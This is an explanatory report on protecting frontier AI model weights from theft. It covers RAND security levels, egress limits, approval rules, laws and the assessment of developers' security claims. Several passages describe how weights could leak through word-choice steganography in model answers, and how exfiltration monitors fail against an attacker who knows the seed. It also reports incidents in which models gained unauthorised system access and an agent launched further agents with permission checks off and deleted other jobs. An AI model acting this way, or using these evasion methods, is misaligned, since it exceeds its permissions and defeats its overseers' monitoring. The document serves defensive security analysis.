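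The simplest option is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that lets customers send in text and get tokens back. The reviewers have to consider what a function could reveal over many uses. A function that returns one weight at a time can still expose the model, because a program can call it a trillion times. Letting engineers choose any loss function (the formula that scores a model's errors) is also dangerous, because someone can design one whose scores reveal the weights.

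Researchers who need more freedom can run any code in a locked environment that tightly limits how much data can leave. In RAND's example, the environment releases 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is less than 0.2% of Larkmoor's file. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, for at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 167 years to take two terabytes, but 50 accounts working together could take a compressed copy of 500 gigabytes in ten months. A developer that uses quotas therefore also needs to limit the total taken across all accounts.

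The most flexible arrangement is an isolated room, where engineers can do anything with the weights but the computers have no outside connections and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. It is expensive and hard to expand, and it is secure only if people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper.

These interfaces disrupt research more than most controls do. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) give users full access to the weights. A developer has to rewrite these tools or confine them to the isolated room.

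### A second person's approval

Under two-party authorisation, nobody can reach the weights without someone else's approval. Using the earlier illustrative figures, the chance that at least one of Larkmoor's 12 people helps a thief in a given year is about 1.2%. Those 12 people form 66 pairs, so the chance that at least two of them do so independently is about one in 15,000.

The true benefit is smaller, because a thief doesn't have to recruit the second person. A dishonest researcher can invent a plausible reason for the request, and a busy colleague may approve it without reading it. Larkmoor therefore requires each request to name the task, the model version and how much data will leave.

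The rule also has to cover the software that enforces it. RAND warns that developers must close every way around the approval, such as a "force" option or a route that opens the files directly. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, so an intruder who has taken over several employees' accounts can't push a change through while those employees are asleep.

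Anthropic's threat model excludes "sophisticated insiders", which the company defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's requirement for a second approval makes theft harder for these people, but the company doesn't claim that it would stop them.

The delay is usually tolerable. If each of Larkmoor's 600 requests a year waits ten minutes, the company loses 100 hours. It also needs an approver on call at night.

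### Approved software, devices and networks

Device controls make it harder for attackers to break into an employee's computer and use it to reach sensitive systems, as the LastPass attackers did. Under Anthropic's controls, personal machines couldn't log in to systems that hold weights, and company laptops would block unapproved programs. Sensitive systems would also reject stolen login details used from an outside network. Hardware keys help protect against fake login pages because each key works only with the real site's address.

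A list of approved programs doesn't protect against flaws in those programs, so it has to be short. At SL4, RAND calls for a thorough security review before a program can run on any device with access to the weights. It expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail this review because they depend on so much outside code. Securing one, or building a replacement, would take a large engineering team.

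Separate networks limit what an intruder can reach. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems but, according to Anthropic, did not access the weights. A well-separated network should produce that result, though the agents may not have tried very hard to go further. In its 2026 work, Anthropic also retired shared internal services and made the remaining services verify each other's identity before communicating. Without that check, one compromised program can request data from any service that accepts any request from the internal network.

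Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers must list each permitted destination, and software updates must come through an approved internal source. This prevents a malicious program on the cluster from sending the weights to an address its author chose.

A company can easily believe its network is closed when it isn't. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were in an outside evaluator's test environment and had been told they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. At SL4, RAND recommends detecting such openings by running a program inside the protected system that constantly tries to copy itself and contact an outside address.

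The 2026 work is a rare public indication of the resources such changes require. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, stopped developing most new features, and took some researchers off training. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. These figures include work beyond protecting weights, and they leave out any income the paused features would have earned. Anthropic later said that it had overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those run by third parties.

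### How long a theft takes at different speeds

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. A developer can calculate how long a theft would take by dividing the file size by the permitted speed. Larkmoor's two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, would take 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) to transfer at ten gigabits a second.

| Outbound limit | Full file (2 TB) | Compressed fourfold (500 GB) | Compressed tenfold (200 GB) |
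|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 2,000 days | 500 days | 200 days |
| 100 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

A thief can shrink the weights fourfold by storing each one in four bits instead of 16, and RAND notes that such versions still perform decently. Many models also use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, so even a quarter of the weights might be useful. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their actual size.

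A limit of 100 megabits a second gives a security team 11 hours to respond, which may not be enough if the theft begins on a Friday night. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, stealing even the smallest copy takes more than six months. Larkmoor adopts this daily limit for its research cluster, where people mostly need charts, scores and short samples of text.

The network limit is more reliable when hardware enforces it, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a software setting but can't remotely replace a slow cable with a fast one. Neither kind of limit stops someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

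Anthropic has bandwidth controls but doesn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft from its servers would take. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and very harmful to it. The answer may depend largely on the system, because a research cluster, unlike a public service, can work while sending out very little data.

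### Why a total cap fails for a public service

Suppose Larkmoor's customers receive a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each. That is four terabytes of legitimate text, twice the size of the weights. A cap high enough to allow this traffic would also let a thief take two full copies of the weights a day.

Limits on individual servers help only if the thief controls few of them. If Larkmoor runs 1,000 copies of the model, each sends out about four gigabytes a day, so one compromised copy would need 500 days to leak the full file. A thief who controlled all 1,000 could leak a different thousandth of the file from each and finish in 12 hours.

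A compromised server could hide the stolen data in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. At many points in a sentence, two words fit about equally well, so the server could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. A thief who knows the code could recover the data, but would first have to collect the answers by opening many accounts or intercepting other customers' traffic.

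*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the service's answers on a second, trusted server. A model normally picks each token using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the trusted server has the same model, prompt and seed, it should pick the same tokens. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server already has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel.

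The two servers sometimes choose different tokens even when neither has been tampered with, because tiny rounding differences between GPUs can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. The method therefore estimates how likely it is that rounding caused each unexpected token. On a 30-billion-parameter open model, Rinberg and colleagues cut the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about one terabyte a day, they calculate that theft would take more than 200 days instead of one.

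Larkmoor would gain less time because it has more traffic. Half a per cent of its four terabytes a day is 20 gigabytes. At that rate, a thief who controlled every server and could collect every answer would have the full file in 100 days, or a 500-gigabyte copy in 25. False alarms are also a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to each token, even 0.01% would mean 100 million falsely flagged tokens a day.

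A follow-up from October 2026, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), addresses the false alarms by combining weak evidence from many answers instead of raising an alarm over a single token. Its monitor first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches and how close the tied tokens usually are. It then keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches are more common than normal, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided that prompts and equipment still resemble those used for calibration. A developer that changes its serving software may have to recalibrate the monitor.

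The follow-up tested four open models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers per setting. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor caught every attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. The 2025 rule, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, missed all of these attacks and flagged every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to turn flagged tokens into alarms, so this tests one simple way to use their rule.

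An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can limit the hidden data to places where an honest rounding difference would be believable. On one model the monitor caught every such attack at about 0.026 bits per token, but on another it caught none at 0.030. At Larkmoor's volume, 0.030 bits per token is about 3.8 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled every server and collected every answer could take the full file in roughly 530 days, or a 500-gigabyte copy in about 130. With only 1% of the traffic, the thief would need 100 times as long.

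Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such slow leaks may be tolerable for weights but that the method can't protect small secrets. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about 8,500 tokens. Developers should plan for an attacker who has the seed, since the server normally uses it to choose tokens. The tested models were also far smaller than Larkmoor's, and their rates of honest mismatches varied widely. Larkmoor would have to measure its own rate before relying on the monitor.

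### Monitoring staff and agents

Other monitoring looks for unusual behaviour inside the company, such as a login at a strange hour or a sudden rise in traffic. RAND's SL3 combines automatic alerts with manual checks of a sample of sensitive activity. RAND also suggests honeypots, which are attractive fakes that trigger an alarm when someone opens them. Larkmoor can make one by giving a file of random numbers the name of its newest model. Many of RAND's experts thought honeypots were ineffective, but this one costs almost nothing.

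AI agents produce far more activity than people can read. In February 2026 Anthropic used a model to check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding agent made or ran for more than 90% of employees. This produced around 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false alarms, a third summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a test on 187 invented cases of subtle attacks, the first model caught 91%. The cases were mainly about sabotage, so they don't show how well the system would detect an agent copying weights. By August Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

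### What RAND adds at SL4 and SL5

Many of the controls described so far belong to SL3 or below. Against state attackers, RAND assumes that any ordinary software may contain a flaw the attacker already knows, so it recommends building the most important protections into hardware and buildings.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | A few managed sites, on dedicated machines | A physically separate system with few connections | A fully isolated network, or devices that cannot output the weights |
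| Output limit | On some research interfaces, for example 1% of the file a year | On all network connections, set by hardware, for example 5% a year | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any route |
| Physical access | Locked or guarded at all times; monthly searches for hidden devices | No phones or laptops nearby; no one or two people can enter without further approval | Armed guards; nobody works alone; frequent inspection of every device |
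| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An independent layer is one that should still protect the weights if all the others fail. If independent layers each had a 10% chance of failing, two would fail together 1% of the time and four would fail together 0.01% of the time. Real layers are rarely this independent, because one administrator may control several of them or several may share a flaw.

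SL4 also replaces general-purpose computers at the boundary with simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code. One-way connections send logs to a separate network, where an intruder can't edit them. The security team grows to about 100 people and must include experts who can find zero-days. RAND doubts that standard cloud service can meet SL4, which requires at least a separate room for the developer's machines. Larkmoor will therefore have to negotiate a special arrangement for its rented site or move the weights out.

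For Larkmoor, RAND's example limit of 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 kilobits a second. The public service sends out 40 times that yearly limit in a day. Larkmoor can apply the limit to training, research and storage, but not to the servers that answer customers. It has to rely on checking outputs there, and it can't claim to meet SL4 as RAND describes it. RAND says that finding the right figure needs more research.

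A developer with a model of Larkmoor's size should also set a lower limit than RAND's 50 gigabytes a month for SL5, which would let out a 500-gigabyte copy in ten months. A thief couldn't simply use the whole allowance, though, because several people have to review anything that leaves the isolated network, and SL4's tighter limit still applies to network connections.

For models that serve customers, RAND proposes a new device based on the hardware security module, which companies use to protect encryption keys. Such a module can use a key without releasing it. The new device would run and fine-tune the model but have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, is a step toward such a device, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it.

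### The SL5 Standard

RAND described SL5 in a few pages and left much of the engineering open. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to fill in the details. It is a preliminary draft, written in March 2026 and posted in May, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

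The draft adds to NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a company that already uses those controls can see what changes. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and leaves out quick changes such as tightening a password rule. A developer can't quickly add shielding to a finished data centre, for example. Later versions will connect these measures to the many ordinary controls that SL5 also requires.

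Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer that is close to automating its AI research. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This makes their most drastic requirement, a network with no outside connections, easier to accept.

That network contains smaller isolated areas, called "Weight Enclaves", for every system that needs the weights directly, including training, inference and interpretability systems. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run there, and programmers may not try out code interactively. The model can still design experiments, which run outside the enclave on confined machines with few permissions. Data from outside stays in a separate area until software has screened it for hidden attacks on the models, and people review whatever the software flags.

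Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if nobody notices an attack. Developers can reduce legitimate output by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, summarising results, or sending only an experiment plan to a weaker model outside. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs. The draft doesn't yet set a limit, so two developers could follow it and allow very different transfer speeds.

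It also sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Vetting at the upper levels includes interviews with the person and their references. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough against foreign intelligence services without government help. They are also unsure whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned data, or secure long-distance connections between sites.

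### What a data centre needs years in advance

The protected areas follow US government rules for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that also blocks sound, and there are no windows unless a safety code requires them. Entrances have two interlocking doors so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Builders must also shield the area against radio signals and condition its power supply, because equipment can leak information through both.

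Racks for the most sensitive systems need their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send a message. The draft specifies shielding that cuts signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold in power, but leaves open whether racks need that much.

Decisions about AI chips have to come even earlier. SL5 calls for chips that can keep the host computer out of their memory, encrypt data travelling between chips, prove which software they are running, and resist physical tampering. A manufacturer has to include these features before tapeout, when it sends the final design to the factory. A developer that waits until the chips are on sale can only choose among the features they already have.

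Each enclave has to fit within one facility and may have no network connection to another enclave. Transfers above the output limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. Larkmoor therefore couldn't run one training job across its two data centres in the usual way, so a future SL5 site would need enough power and space for the whole job. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with a daily exchange of disks, but they call the idea speculative.

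Larkmoor doesn't need SL5 for its current model, but it can choose a site with room for a shielded building and include the chip features in its next purchasing contract. Both cost far less than rebuilding later and leave the company free to decide against SL5.

### Whether any developer can keep out a determined state

Sceptics think no set of measures can protect weights in daily use from a state's highest-priority operation. The weights pass through chips, software and buildings that thousands of people helped to make, and an attacker needs only one weakness. Written policies never cover every possible method of attack. Companies also often find the strictest measure too inconvenient, adopt a weaker one and call it equivalent. Even RAND's SL5 includes "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", which a sceptic could take as the first such compromise.

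RAND accepts part of this argument. It believes standard products and practices can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and its cautious definition of SL5 allows for the same doubt.

The best argument for trying these measures is that some of them work even when the attacker knows of a software flaw that the defender doesn't. If hardware physically limits outbound data to 100 gigabytes a year, a better hacking tool won't let a spy agency extract data any faster. To get around the limit, the agency has to recruit an insider, tamper with equipment or remove a drive from a guarded room. States can do all of this, but these methods take longer, carry more risk of exposure, and are harder to repeat against several companies at once.

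Part of the disagreement is about how long the protection has to last. To have an 80% chance of keeping its weights for two years, a developer must keep the annual chance of theft to about 11%. Nobody can measure whether a system achieves that, because there is no publicly known top-priority operation against one built to SL5. But if open models catch up within a year or two, a long delay is worth nearly as much as permanent protection. A developer cannot justify claiming that its weights are secure against states, but it can reasonably claim to have made theft slower and more expensive.

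Limiting egress can delay theft, but it doesn't stop an attacker who wants to damage the weights. In *Security*, a talk from the task force's early months, Thiergart (2025) argued that rival states would have more reason to sabotage each other's AI projects as the gap between them closed and they began automating research. To protect against sabotage, a developer needs controls on who can change the code, data and weights.

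### The cost in research speed

In the same talk, Thiergart warned against simply copying government practice. American security clearances take too long for the industry, many of its technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Dividing research into strict compartments would also reduce productivity too much.

The 2026 draft avoids some of these problems by replacing government clearances with private vetting and allowing secured offices in cities such as San Francisco, linked to the data centres by encrypted connections. But it keeps the ban on interactive coding inside the enclaves, which could badly slow some researchers. A researcher studying a model's internals may try an idea, look at the result and try another within minutes. If testing and signing the code took a day each time, ten attempts would take two working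 weeks instead of an afternoon. Research that uses only the model's outputs can continue outside the enclave at closer to its usual speed.

Serving customers is harder still. Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5, and a fully isolated network rules out an ordinary public API. A developer that depends on sales would have to either keep its best model out of its products or run a public copy at a lower security level, where a thief could target it instead.

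Larkmoor therefore plans to use the strictest controls only for its next model, from the first useful training snapshot until release. During those months a theft would do the most damage, and the model has no customers to serve. Researchers who need to experiment freely can use an older model, but will have to repeat their most important results on the new one under the strict controls, which slow the work.

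## Judging whether a developer's weights are secure

A regulator, customer or investor who wants to know whether a developer's weights are secure usually has to work from documents, most of which the developer wrote. Laws in the European Union and California, and soon in New York, require large developers to protect their weights or publish how they do. But these laws let the developer choose which attackers to defend against. An assessor therefore has to find out which attackers the developer chose and how good the evidence is that its defences work.

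### What the law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that frontier models passed in 2023. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate", though one of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes) mentions model theft and accidental leaks. The provider must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

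A company can show that it meets these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. A company that signs the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets a "security goal", which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. These attackers must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, and the company decides whether to add states. The third draft, from March 2025, set a minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, but the final text sets no level.

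The Code also lists measures, such as encryption, staff screening, regular tests in which people try to break in, and a register of every place that stores the weights. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. It describes its goal and measures in a report to the AI Office, and the public sees a summary at most. These security commitments don't cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

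California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works mainly by requiring developers to publish information. It applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". "Unreleased model weights" most naturally means any weights the developer hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use through an API.

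New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law, but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter.

| Text | Duty to protect weights | Deadline for reporting a theft | Attackers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Adequate" protection | Without undue delay, if the incident is serious | None |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Measures that meet the company's own security goal | Five days | Non-state outsiders and insiders; others are the company's choice |
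| California SB 53 | Follow the company's own published framework | 15 days, if the theft causes death or injury | "Internal or external parties" |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | 72 hours, for similar incidents | Largely as in California |

Suppose a thief copies Larkmoor's weights and nobody has been harmed yet. If Larkmoor has signed the Code, it has five days to tell the AI Office. In California, SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to a death or injury, and that harm might happen months later or never come to light.

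None of these texts requires the CSF, ISO 27001 or a particular RAND level. California's law requires a developer to describe how it uses national and international standards, but lets the developer choose which ones. A company could comply while openly stating that it doesn't try to stop foreign intelligence services.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Larkmoor claims that nobody can copy its weights without a second person's approval. An assessor might receive six kinds of evidence for this claim, listed from weakest to strongest.

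| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Managers have adopted the rule | Whether anyone follows it |
| Certificate | An auditor saw the process work in a sample, if the weight servers were in scope | Routes around the approval software |
| Developer's own risk report | The company publicly stands by the claim, perhaps with exceptions | Whatever the company has redacted or hasn't noticed |
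| Outside review without inside access | The claim fits the company's other statements and its known incidents | Whether the control exists |
| Outside review with inside access | How the software works, who can change it and what the logs record | Flaws the reviewers didn't look for |
| Attack exercise | Whether a particular team could get a file out | Attackers with more skill, time or money |

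This order applies to evidence that security is good, but much weaker evidence can be enough to show that it is bad. If Larkmoor's policy lets directors skip the approval, the claim is false and nobody needs to test it. Similarly, a reviewer with no inside access can use public statements to show that a developer falls short of a level, but not that it has reached one.

Weaknesses that a developer admits in its risk report deserve more trust than strengths it claims. SB 53 makes those claims somewhat more credible, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

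Even an honest company can report only the risks it knows about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic corrected its February report in August 2026, writing that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Workers at outside companies use these platforms to rate the model's answers. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. This failure involved misuse of the models, but a company can overlook a copy of its weights in the same way.

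Another incident in the August report comes closer to theft. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and it started further agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. According to the blog commentary on the report, the company found out only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs. An agent that only copied a file might have gone unnoticed.

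An outside reviewer might find such gaps sooner. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can request an external review of the risk report. thezvi notes that it had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

### What an attack exercise is worth

The value of an attack exercise depends on its rules. If the testers may attack only the company's public website, their failure to break in is almost no evidence that the weights are secure.

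Larkmoor gives six testers eight weeks to remove a file of random numbers from the weight servers. Three start from outside the company, and the others start with a working account that belongs to one of the 12 people who can request access to the weights. Larkmoor includes the second group because a patient attacker will probably get such an account eventually, and because it wants to know what a dishonest employee could do. Only two executives know the dates, so the security team can't prepare.

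The testers may not bribe or threaten anyone, and the cloud company allows them to attack only some of its systems, so the exercise can't test several of the routes that states use. The team falls between OC2 and OC3 on RAND's measures of people, time and money. If the team fails, Larkmoor has some evidence that it can stop professional criminals, but very little that it can stop intelligence services.

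One failed attempt is weak evidence that the weights are secure, even against criminals. Larkmoor would need 29 failed attempts in a row to show with 95% confidence that a similar team succeeds less than 10% of the time. That calculation assumes independent attempts and unchanged defences, and neither assumption is realistic. The list of weaknesses the testers found is usually more useful than knowing whether they got the file. The assessor should ask for that list and check which weaknesses the company has fixed.

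A good tester can miss a lot, as a test of Anthropic's agent monitoring shows. Early in 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks looking for ways to defeat the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. According to thezvi, none was as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. A company that hadn't known about the worst weaknesses could easily have found the result reassuring.

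Uninvited break-ins also provide evidence about a developer's security. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Like Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic, the case shows that a small team can get into a frontier developer's systems. It doesn't show that the Hacktron team could have reached the weights. An assessor should ask how far the intruders got, what stopped them, and whether the company noticed the intrusion before they reported it.

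### The reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, including those working for China. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The rating applies to the companies, not to individual models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*), so it doesn't show whether either company protects an unreleased model more strictly than the rest.

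*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their systems. She said the two developers are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers far too low against a capable state such as China. She said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access. These measures could slow model development. Rosen also wants the US government to give developers classified threat assessments and specialist help.

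Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, put more of the responsibility on the companies, saying they could do much more and "should frankly be required to". The two proposals complement each other. A developer can't easily design defences against a state's methods if the government keeps what it knows about them secret, but a developer that has this information may still choose to spend its money on training rather than security.

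Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because a reviewer without access can't check who has permission to read the weights or whether an egress limit works. Press accounts also don't explain how the reviewers scored each company, and Reuters could not verify the story. Other outlets repeated it, including the Greek edition of HuffPost (Georgakopoulos, 2026, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*), but they relied on the same two unnamed people, so they add no independent confirmation.

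Anthropic's own statements nevertheless support much of the conclusion. SL3 covers insiders, but Anthropic's security goal excludes the insiders best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic is therefore below SL3 on at least this point, whatever a reviewer might find on its servers. A separate assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes the security of frontier companies in general as broadly equivalent to SL3.

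There is good evidence that Anthropic's security is around SL3, and no public evidence that it is higher. The assessment of OpenAI depends more heavily on the unnamed sources and Rosen's judgement. An outsider can't tell whether either company is at SL3 or just below it, but the difference matters little to a state attacker, which SL3 isn't designed to stop.

### What Anthropic leaves out of scope

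Anthropic applies a set of protections called ASL-3 to its more capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic described them as protecting the weights against most non-state attackers, including criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It listed the attackers it didn't claim to stop:

- state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with new attack methods or by recruiting insiders
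- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process weights

Anthropic has changed its reason for treating states and the strongest non-state groups as out of scope. In an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its rules for managing catastrophic risk, the company reasoned that tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. By February it was saying that defence against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later reason should worry an assessor more, because it does not imply, as the earlier one did, that a theft by a state would do little additional harm.

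The August report still left sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks out of scope. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could meet the higher standard. According to the blog commentary, Anthropic also expects the task to become harder, because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies and because models' abilities are improving faster than defences. thezvi objects to leaving states out of scope when the company has a model as capable as Model 2.

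Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter than its own practice. According to thezvi, the current RSP recommends that theft of weights not significantly increase the risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic also plans ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers, and wants to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. An assessor should give credit only for what is already in place, although these plans show that Anthropic takes the problem seriously.

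Anthropic redacted parts of both reports. In February it withheld one whole appendix and part of its note on second-person approval, citing public safety. In August it withheld caveats on six of its ten listed security controls without saying which six. Describing a weakness in public would help a thief, but a reader who can't tell which controls have caveats can't fully rely on any of them. A withheld caveat could be trivial, or it could be that the egress limit doesn't apply to one cluster.

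SB 53 allows a developer to make security redactions in the documents it must publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the security concern allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An assessor with the legal power to request that version should do so.

### The dispute over who counts as an insider

Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders led to a long argument about whether the company was keeping its earlier commitments. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that it probably wasn't. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Its weights run on machines belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Habryka argued that a team at one of these companies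 would have almost unlimited physical access to those machines if an executive supported it.

He thought an attempt was unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider one worth the risk in the following year, and about a 50% chance that at least one had a team capable of it. These are guesses, but his complaint was that a company can't promise it is protected against corporate spies while quietly excluding the ones with the best access and some of the strongest motives.

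Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same ASL-3 protections in the cloud as everywhere else. He later added that a May 2025 policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the essay's concerns. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorised access, and cited a definition from the US agency CISA that he thought supported this.

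Habryka found that reading unnatural because the policy listed "internal employees" as a group and dealt with suppliers separately. He estimated that Karnofsky's definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the security promise, whereas readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

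The two men were counting partly different groups of people as insiders. The policy defined a sophisticated insider by access to "systems that process model weights", which could include anyone who can log in to a server or walk up to it. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and said he wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. He later said that cloud staff with physical access but no authorisation were in scope, and that his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them.

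At Larkmoor, 12 people may request access to the weights. Suppose another 60 administrators and cloud technicians work on the machines that hold them. Excluding only the 12 would leave a fairly small gap, which second-person approval partly covers, but excluding all 72 would leave out most of the people a thief might try to bribe.

Habryka has the better argument about the policy's wording, since most readers would not expect "insider" to include a competitor's executives. The exchange doesn't establish whether the company failed to protect its weights. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy, but the February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights and didn't specify whether they had to be employees.

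The exclusion also affects protection against outsiders. A criminal gang is in scope, but it can hack the laptop of an employee who is out of scope and use that person's permissions. An assessor should ask whether the company excludes only dishonest insiders or also excludes attacks made through an honest insider's account.

### What other developers have published

The other large developers describe their security goals in quite different terms, which makes comparison difficult.

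Google DeepMind comes closest to using RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended a security level for each dangerous ability, from SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations apply to the field as a whole and don't certify that Google has reached those levels.

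The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out security controls for models with "High" capability, including access management and several layers of defence. It did not use RAND's levels. OpenAI had not yet specified controls for the next capability level, "Critical", and said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified them.

xAI stated in its August 2025 risk framework that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. This names a type of attacker, which is helpful, but leaves states out. The claim is also stronger than Anthropic's, which covers only most non-state attackers, and an assessor should ask xAI for evidence to match.

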